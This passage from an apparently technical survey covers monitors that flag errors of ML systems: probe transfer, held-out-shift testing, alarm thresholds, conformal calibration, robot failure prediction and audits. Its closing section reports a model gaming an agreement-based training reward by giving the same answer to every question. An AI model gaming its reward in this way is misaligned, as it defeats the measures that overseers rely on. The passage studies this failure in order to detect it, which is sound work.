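Even 0.689 may overstate how well the probe would work in new situations. The fitting and test episodes used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the probe may have recognised familiar scenes. Mahato and Ren also note that the probe may respond to general image quality or to progress through the task. If failures tend to come late, a monitor that used only the time since the start could score above chance. They compared the probe with a measure of how much the robot's actions varied under small image changes, which had an AUROC of 0.496 on the black-rectangle runs. They did not compare the probe with a detector that uses only the images.

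### Truthfulness probes on new tasks

Probes on language models also transfer poorly between different kinds of task. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker et al., 2024) studied four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on ten data sets. Probes detected errors much better when they used the hidden state at the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about Connecticut's capital, instead of the usual last token. On trivia questions, this change raised the AUROC for Mistral-7B-Instruct from 0.71 to 0.85.

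The table shows results for probes trained and tested on the same data set. Output confidence here means the lowest raw score the model gave to any token in the answer.

| Model and detector | Trivia | Pronouns (Winobias) | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, output confidence | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, probe | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, output confidence | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
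| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, probe | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

This advantage did not carry over to most other data sets. Orgad and colleagues report that probes transferred only between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts. On tasks that need other skills, such as judging whether a film review is positive, transferred probes were no better than output confidence and could be worse. They conclude that these models have several internal signals of correctness instead of one that applies to every task.

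Newer results fit this pattern. Shelmanov and colleagues' uncertainty head transferred from biographies to other texts that also depend on recalling facts. Srey and colleagues' three summary measures transferred better than full hidden states, perhaps because a detector with fewer inputs is less likely to learn details specific to one data set.

### Testing with whole kinds of shift held out

A test for transfer must include shifts that were not used to build the monitor. The following procedure combines the protocol that Mahato and Ren recommend with the comparisons used to measure incremental value.

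1. List the shifts that the system may meet, and group them by kind. Light and heavy versions of the same noise belong to one kind, and so do several drives in the same new city.
2. Hold out whole kinds. If the monitor's training data include light noise, heavy noise does not count as a new shift. Hold out tasks, starting positions and random seeds as well, so that the monitor cannot succeed by recognising a familiar episode.
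3. Choose strengths at which the main output sometimes fails and sometimes succeeds. Make this choice on separate data, so that the test data play no part in it.
4. Add a shift that changes only the labels. For example, keep the same street images but count cyclists as pedestrians. The monitor's scores will be identical, while the main output's error rate changes.
5. Refit nothing. The probe, any fitted line, the calibration and the threshold all stay as they were.
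6. Compare the indicator with output confidence, and with a detector that combines the two. Report AUROC and average precision within each kind of shift, with intervals from resampling whole scenes or episodes.
7. For each kind of shift, compare the reported risk with the actual error rate, both after an alarm and after silence.
8. Repeat the procedure with a different kind held out each time, and report the worst result along with the average.

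In step 4 only the labels change, so no indicator computed from the inputs can detect the shift. The step measures how wrong the reported risks become and tests whether regularly labelling a new sample of outputs would reveal the problem.

The worst result matters because the average can improve even when the indicator hurts performance under one shift. Suppose adding the indicator to output confidence changes the AUROC by +0.06 under noise, +0.05 under blur and −0.05 in a new city. The average gain is 0.02, but a team expanding to new cities would do better with output confidence alone.

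## Setting the alarm threshold and running the monitor

A monitor that passes these tests still only produces a score, so a team has to choose theGitHub threshold at which to act, such as by sending an output to a reviewer, withholding an answer or stopping a robot. How well a threshold works depends on how often the main output is wrong, which can change even when the monitor stays the same.

### One detector at two error rates

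Consider a system that produces 100,000 outputs a day. Its monitor catches 60% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct outputs.

| | 2% of outputs are wrong | 20% of outputs are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 1,200 | 12,000 |
| False alarms | 4,900 | 4,000 |
| Precision | 20% | 75% |
| Errors without an alarm | 800 | 8,000 |
| Error rate among outputs without an alarm | 0.9% | 9.5% |

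If π is the share of outputs that are wrong, then

precision = π × recall / [π × recall + (1 − π) × false alarm rate]

At a 2% error rate, correct outputs outnumber errors by 49 to 1. For half of the alarms to be right, the detector would have to be 49 times as likely to flag an error as a correct output, but it is only 12 times as likely.

Precision measured on test data can therefore be badly wrong in use. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) describes a detector that averaged 95.5% precision on two data sets in which at least 82% of cases were genuine. On a third set, where only 10.5% were genuine, its precision was 18.3%. The formula above predicted 17.7%.

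As in the foggy-week example, AUROC doesn't change with the error rate. Here it is 0.775 at both rates. A second detector that catches 95% of errors and flags 40% of correct outputs has the same AUROC, but at a 2% error rate it would raise 1,900 true alarms and 39,200 false ones. Real detectors can also have a high AUROC but low precision. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.879 for a detector whose precision would be only 7.6% if 2% of runs were attacks.

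### A fixed review budget

Reviewing the 6,100 daily alarms in the first column would take about 200 hours at two minutes each. A team that can review only 1,000 outputs a day can set the threshold at the 99th percentile of recent scores to flag the 1,000 highest-scoring outputs, which works even with uncalibrated scores as long as they rank the outputs well.

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested language models that check scientific papers for invented references, a task where reviewers' time is the main limit. If 2% of references were invented, about 16% of the most precise model's alarms would be correct. For the model that flagged the most references, including 70% of the genuine ones, fewer than 3% of alarms would be correct. Kim and colleagues conclude that the false alarm rate largely determines whether a checker is usable, because a person has to check every alarm.

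A fixed review budget produces the same number of alarms even when the main output gets worse. If the error rate across 100,000 outputs rises from 2% to 20%, 1,000 reviews can find at most 5% of the errors instead of 50%. Reviewers would notice that a larger share of the alarms were justified, so a team should track that share.

### The cost of a miss against the cost of a false alarm

With known costs, a team can calculate the threshold. Let p be the risk that an output is wrong. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

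p × C_caught + (1 − p) × C_false ≤ p × C_missed + (1 − p) × C_correct

where the four costs are those of a caught error, a false alarm, a missed error and a correct output without an alarm. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026) solves this for p, which gives the threshold

τ = (C_false − C_correct) / [(C_false − C_correct) + (C_missed − C_caught)]

If a review costs 1, a missed error costs 20 and reviewers recognise every error they see, then τ = 1/(1 + 19) = 5%. The team should review any output with at least a 5% risk of error, even though most of these alarms may be false. The same paper applies the formula to detecting an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. As the assumed probability of a stroke rises from 2.5% to 5.5%, the best threshold falls from 38% to 22%.

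Costs also determine which of the two detectors with an AUROC of 0.775 to use. The table gives the total daily cost at a 2% error rate.

| | A miss costs 20 | A miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40,000 | 200,000 |
| Catches 60%, flags 5% of correct outputs | 22,100 | 86,100 |
| Catches 95%, flags 40% of correct outputs | 43,100 | 51,100 |
| Review everything | 100,000 | 100,000 |

When a miss costs 20, the second detector is worse than having no monitor. When a miss costs 100, it is the best option.

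The formula works only if the estimated probabilities are well calibrated, a condition *ERP-RiskBench* (2026) also gives for the simpler version it uses to find fraud and other financial risks. Heads trained on artificially balanced data, such as the collision monitor of Xiong and colleagues, would need to be recalibrated first.

A change in the error rate also makes the probabilities wrong. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) corrects each score using the old and new base rates. The corrected odds, with odds defined as p/(1 − p), are the reported odds multiplied by the new odds of an error and divided by the old odds. For example, if the error rate rises from 2% to 20%, a reported risk of 5% becomes about 39%. The correction assumes that the distribution of scores has stayed the same among the errors and among the correct outputs.

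Errors of the same size can differ greatly in how much harm they cause. For example, a driving system can safely mispredict the path of a car that is turning away, but not of one that is about to cross its lane. *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor that calculates how prediction errors affect the quality of the car's own plan and raises an alarm only for the harmful ones.

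### Conformal calibration

A team may want to limit false alarms without estimating costs or probabilities. Conformal calibration does this with a set of correct outputs:

1. Collect n outputs known to be correct, none of which the monitor was trained on, and compute their alarm scores.
2. Choose the highest acceptable false alarm rate α.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the k-th as the threshold, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
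4. Raise an alarm when a new score is above the threshold.

If nine correct outputs have scores of 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.12, 0.15, 0.21, 0.24, 0.33 and 0.58, and α = 20%, then k = 10 × 0.8 = 8 and the threshold is the eighth-lowest score, 0.33. A new correct output is equally likely to take any of the ten positions in the ranking, and only the top two are above 0.33, so the chance of a false alarm is 20%.

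This argument requires exchangeability, meaning that every order of the nine old outputs and the new one is equally likely. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists things that break this assumption for robots, including worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in how operators behave.

For a task with many steps, the usual score is the highest one in the run, because an alarm at any step counts. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) calls this simple but conservative. Scores that are normally high at the start of a run raise the threshold for the later steps too. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) instead uses a threshold that varies over the run.

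Small calibration sets give crude thresholds. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 successful runs and α = 5%, so k = 19 and the threshold is the highest score in the set. With 18 runs, k would still be 19, and no finite threshold would satisfy the rule.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) explains that the guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets, not for each one. With 19 calibration runs and α = 5%, about one calibration set in seven (0.9¹⁹ = 13.5%) gives a false alarm rate above 10%. The guarantee also does not cover detection. A score unrelated to errors would satisfy it but catch only about 5% of errors.

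### Coverage and the error rate among accepted outputs

When a system withholds flagged outputs, its users care mainly about the outputs it accepts. Coverage is the share of outputs accepted. In the first example, coverage is 93.9% and the error rate among accepted outputs is 0.9%. When 20% of outputs are wrong, coverage falls to 84% and the error rate among accepted outputs rises to 9.5%.

No detector can reach a low accepted error rate without withholding enough outputs. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum share to withhold as

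(μ − α) / (1 − α)

where μ is the error rate before withholding and α is now the target for accepted outputs. With μ = 20% and α = 5%, the minimum is 15.8%, and only a detector that withheld nothing but errors could achieve it. The example detector withholds 16% and still leaves 9.5% errors. For one set of factual questions, where five language models were wrong 80% of the time on average, a 10% target would require withholding at least 78% of the answers.

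When many thresholds are tried on the calibration data, the most permissive one that meets the target may do so only by luck. This is because loosening the threshold can raise or lower the error rate among accepted outputs, depending on whether the next output accepted is wrong or right. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a selection rule of this kind misses the target on new data.

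Kotte avoids this by testing the strictest threshold first, then loosening it step by step and stopping at the first failure. The test includes a safety margin. In the simplest version, a threshold passes if the observed error rate plus √(log(2/δ)/(2n)) does not exceed the target, where n is the number of accepted calibration outputs and δ is the allowed risk of certifying a threshold whose true error rate is above the target. With δ = 10% and an observed error rate of 5%, the lowest target that passes is 8.9% for 1,000 accepted outputs and 6.2% for 10,000.

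### Alarm timing in robots

An alarm must come early enough to act on, as it often did when Xiong and colleagues connected their collision monitor to a car's brakes. Averaging scores over several frames reduces noise but delays the alarm. Average detection time means little on its own. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) points out that a detector can keep it short by flagging every run immediately.

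Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, measured alarm timing relative to the moment of failure. They trained a small recurrent network on the internal features of two vision-language-action models, which are robot controllers of the same kind as OpenVLA. They used a language model to identify from the videos when each failed run went wrong, defined as when the mistake became apparent or a human operator would have taken over.

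They compared four ways of labelling the steps of failed runs. The score below is the area under the curve of early detections against false alarms, up to a 40% false alarm rate, as a percentage of the maximum. An early detection is an alarm at or before the marked failure. All results are for simulated tasks that were not in the training data.

| Steps labelled as failure | New tasks | New combinations of familiar elements | New skills |
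|---|---|---|---|
| All steps up to the failure (later steps left out) | 40.2 | 47.0 | 39.0 |
| Last 2.4 seconds before the failure (later steps left out) | 39.9 | 36.6 | 25.5 |
| Every step of the run | 38.4 | 31.3 | 21.6 |
| Last 2.4 seconds before the failure and all later steps | 31.3 | 25.0 | 17.0 |

The choice matters little for new tasks, except that the last method does worse, but it matters a great deal for new skills. The differences were smaller on a second, smaller benchmark. Podolinsky and colleagues had expected that steps after a failure would teach the network to recognise runs that had already failed, such as one with a dropped cup, rather than runs about to fail. The best labels mark even the first step of a failed run as a failure, so they may also reward the network for merely recognising hard tasks.

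On a physical robot, the network scored 25.8, barely above the best earlier method's 25.1. It scored lower than that method when the researchers shifted the marked failure times one second later.

Their method uses successful and failed calibration runs to find thresholds that, with 90% confidence, keep false alarms below one target and early detections above another. With targets of 20% and 35%, it found a threshold in seven of 14 experiments. In five of those seven, false alarms also stayed below the target on unfamiliar tasks. Conformal calibration always gave a threshold, and its false alarms averaged 19.2% on familiar tasks, in line with its guarantee. On unfamiliar tasks, they averaged 37.2%, and it met the 20% target in only three of 14 experiments. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the results for the stricter method leave out the seven experiments in which it found no threshold.

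The two targets also set a lower limit on precision, which was 71% in these experiments, where more than half of the runs failed. If 2% of runs failed, the same targets would guarantee only about 3%.

#### A trained trigger compared with conformal thresholds

In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) studied when a robot should ask a person for help. Their controller generates each short sequence of movements as a series of tokens. They computed four measures of uncertainty for every token, including entropy, and a small transformer used these measures from the whole series to decide whether the robot needed help at that step. They trained one version on an expert's label for every step and another only on whether each run succeeded.

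The comparison used conformal thresholds on a single number per step, either entropy or perplexity (a measure of how improbable the chosen tokens were). The researchers set these thresholds to miss at most 20% of the steps where the robot needed help. The table gives results on familiar tasks, judged against the expert's labels.

| Help trigger | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on step labels | 0.887 | 0.800 | 0.784 |
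| Trained on run outcomes | 0.762 | 0.853 | 0.185 |
| Conformal threshold on entropy | 0.484 | 0.323 | 0.818 |
| Conformal threshold on perplexity | 0.457 | 0.311 | 0.813 |

The conformal thresholds met their guarantee by missing fewer than 20% of the steps where the robot needed help, but they flagged more than two thirds of all steps to do so. The figures imply that the robot needed help at about 27% of steps, so a trigger that never asked for help would have had an accuracy of about 0.73. The thresholds flagged so many steps because the scores poorly separate steps that need help from steps that don't, not because the calibration failed. A team could also apply conformal calibration to the trained trigger's score.

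In failed runs, the trigger trained on step labels sent its first help request after 5.6 steps on average, compared with 7.9 for the trigger trained on outcomes. It also interrupted successful runs more often, with 0.71 requests per run compared with 0.12. When the researchers moved objects and added unfamiliar ones, the step-label trigger's recall fell to 0.427, while the conformal threshold on entropy still had a recall of 0.748.

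### Auditing outputs without an alarm

Reviewers who check only the alarms learn the monitor's precision but not how many errors it misses. A team can estimate the missed errors by labeling a random sample of the outputs that raised no alarm. In the first example, 500 of these outputs would contain about four errors. If the main output's error rate rose to 20%, a sample of the same size would contain about 48, so one day's audit would reveal the change.

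Measuring a low error rate takes longer. After a week, the team would have 3,500 labels and could estimate the rate at about 0.85%, plus or minus 0.3 percentage points at 95% confidence. That range implies roughly 500 to 1,100 missed errors a day and a recall between 52% and 70%. If a sample of 300 contains no errors, the team can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%.

The audit labels can also be used to recalibrate the monitor, but they must be weighted. If reviewers label every alarm and only 500 of the 93,900 other outputs, each of those 500 labels should get a weight of about 188. Without the weights, the refitted monitor would greatly overestimate the risk of error.

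### Rechecking after each update

An update to the main model can change its features, its errors and how the two are related. Karli and colleagues tested their trigger in simulated tasks, on a version of the controller fine-tuned on different data. The trigger trained on step labels from the real robot caught 39% of the failed runs, while one trained on simulated runs caught 91%. Training on more varied real-world runs raised the first trigger's catch rate to 72%.

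A hosted model can change while keeping the same name. When Kim and colleagues repeated their test of Claude Opus 4.7 as a reference checker, its false alarm rate had risen from 7.2% in May 2026 to 15.4% in September. If 2% of references were invented and the model caught 91% of them, this increase alone would reduce its precision from about 20% to 11%.

Before a new version of the model goes into use, a team should run it on a labelled set, recalibrate the scores and reset the threshold. The computation can be quick. Podolinsky and colleagues' network trains in seven seconds, and setting its threshold takes milliseconds. Most of the work is collecting and labelling new runs, of which they used 158 to 209 for each calibration.

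These checks are still needed if the threshold adjusts automatically during use. The method Kotte tested changes the threshold after each output based on whether the output was right, so it needs a steady supply of labels. It helped when the data changed gradually. But in 14 of the 16 transfers to a different data set where the model's error rate was above the target, both fixed and adjusted thresholds missed the target.

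### Training the main model on the indicator's score

Training the main model to improve its score on the error indicator can make the indicator unreliable, because the model can learn to score well without being right.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used agreement among repeated answers as a training reward. Their 7-billion-parameter model answered each mathematics problem 32 times, and training rewarded every answer that matched the most common one. When the model trained on about 17,000 problems, its accuracy on separate test problems at first rose about as fast as in training with the correct answers. After roughly 400 to 600 steps, accuracy began to fall, and it later collapsed while agreement jumped, because the model had learned to give nearly the same final answer to every question.

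*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows a similar case in which a model's reasoning reached the right result, 68.4 grams, but its final answer was 0. That answer received the full reward because every sampled answer was 0.

On two other sets of problems, however, Shafayat and colleagues found that training on agreement matched the best results of training with correct answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) describes when label-free training works as an unsettled question. The agreement score rises whether training succeeds or fails, so a team cannot use it to tell the two apart. They can do so with a small set of problems with known answers, which Shafayat and colleagues recommend using to decide when to stop.
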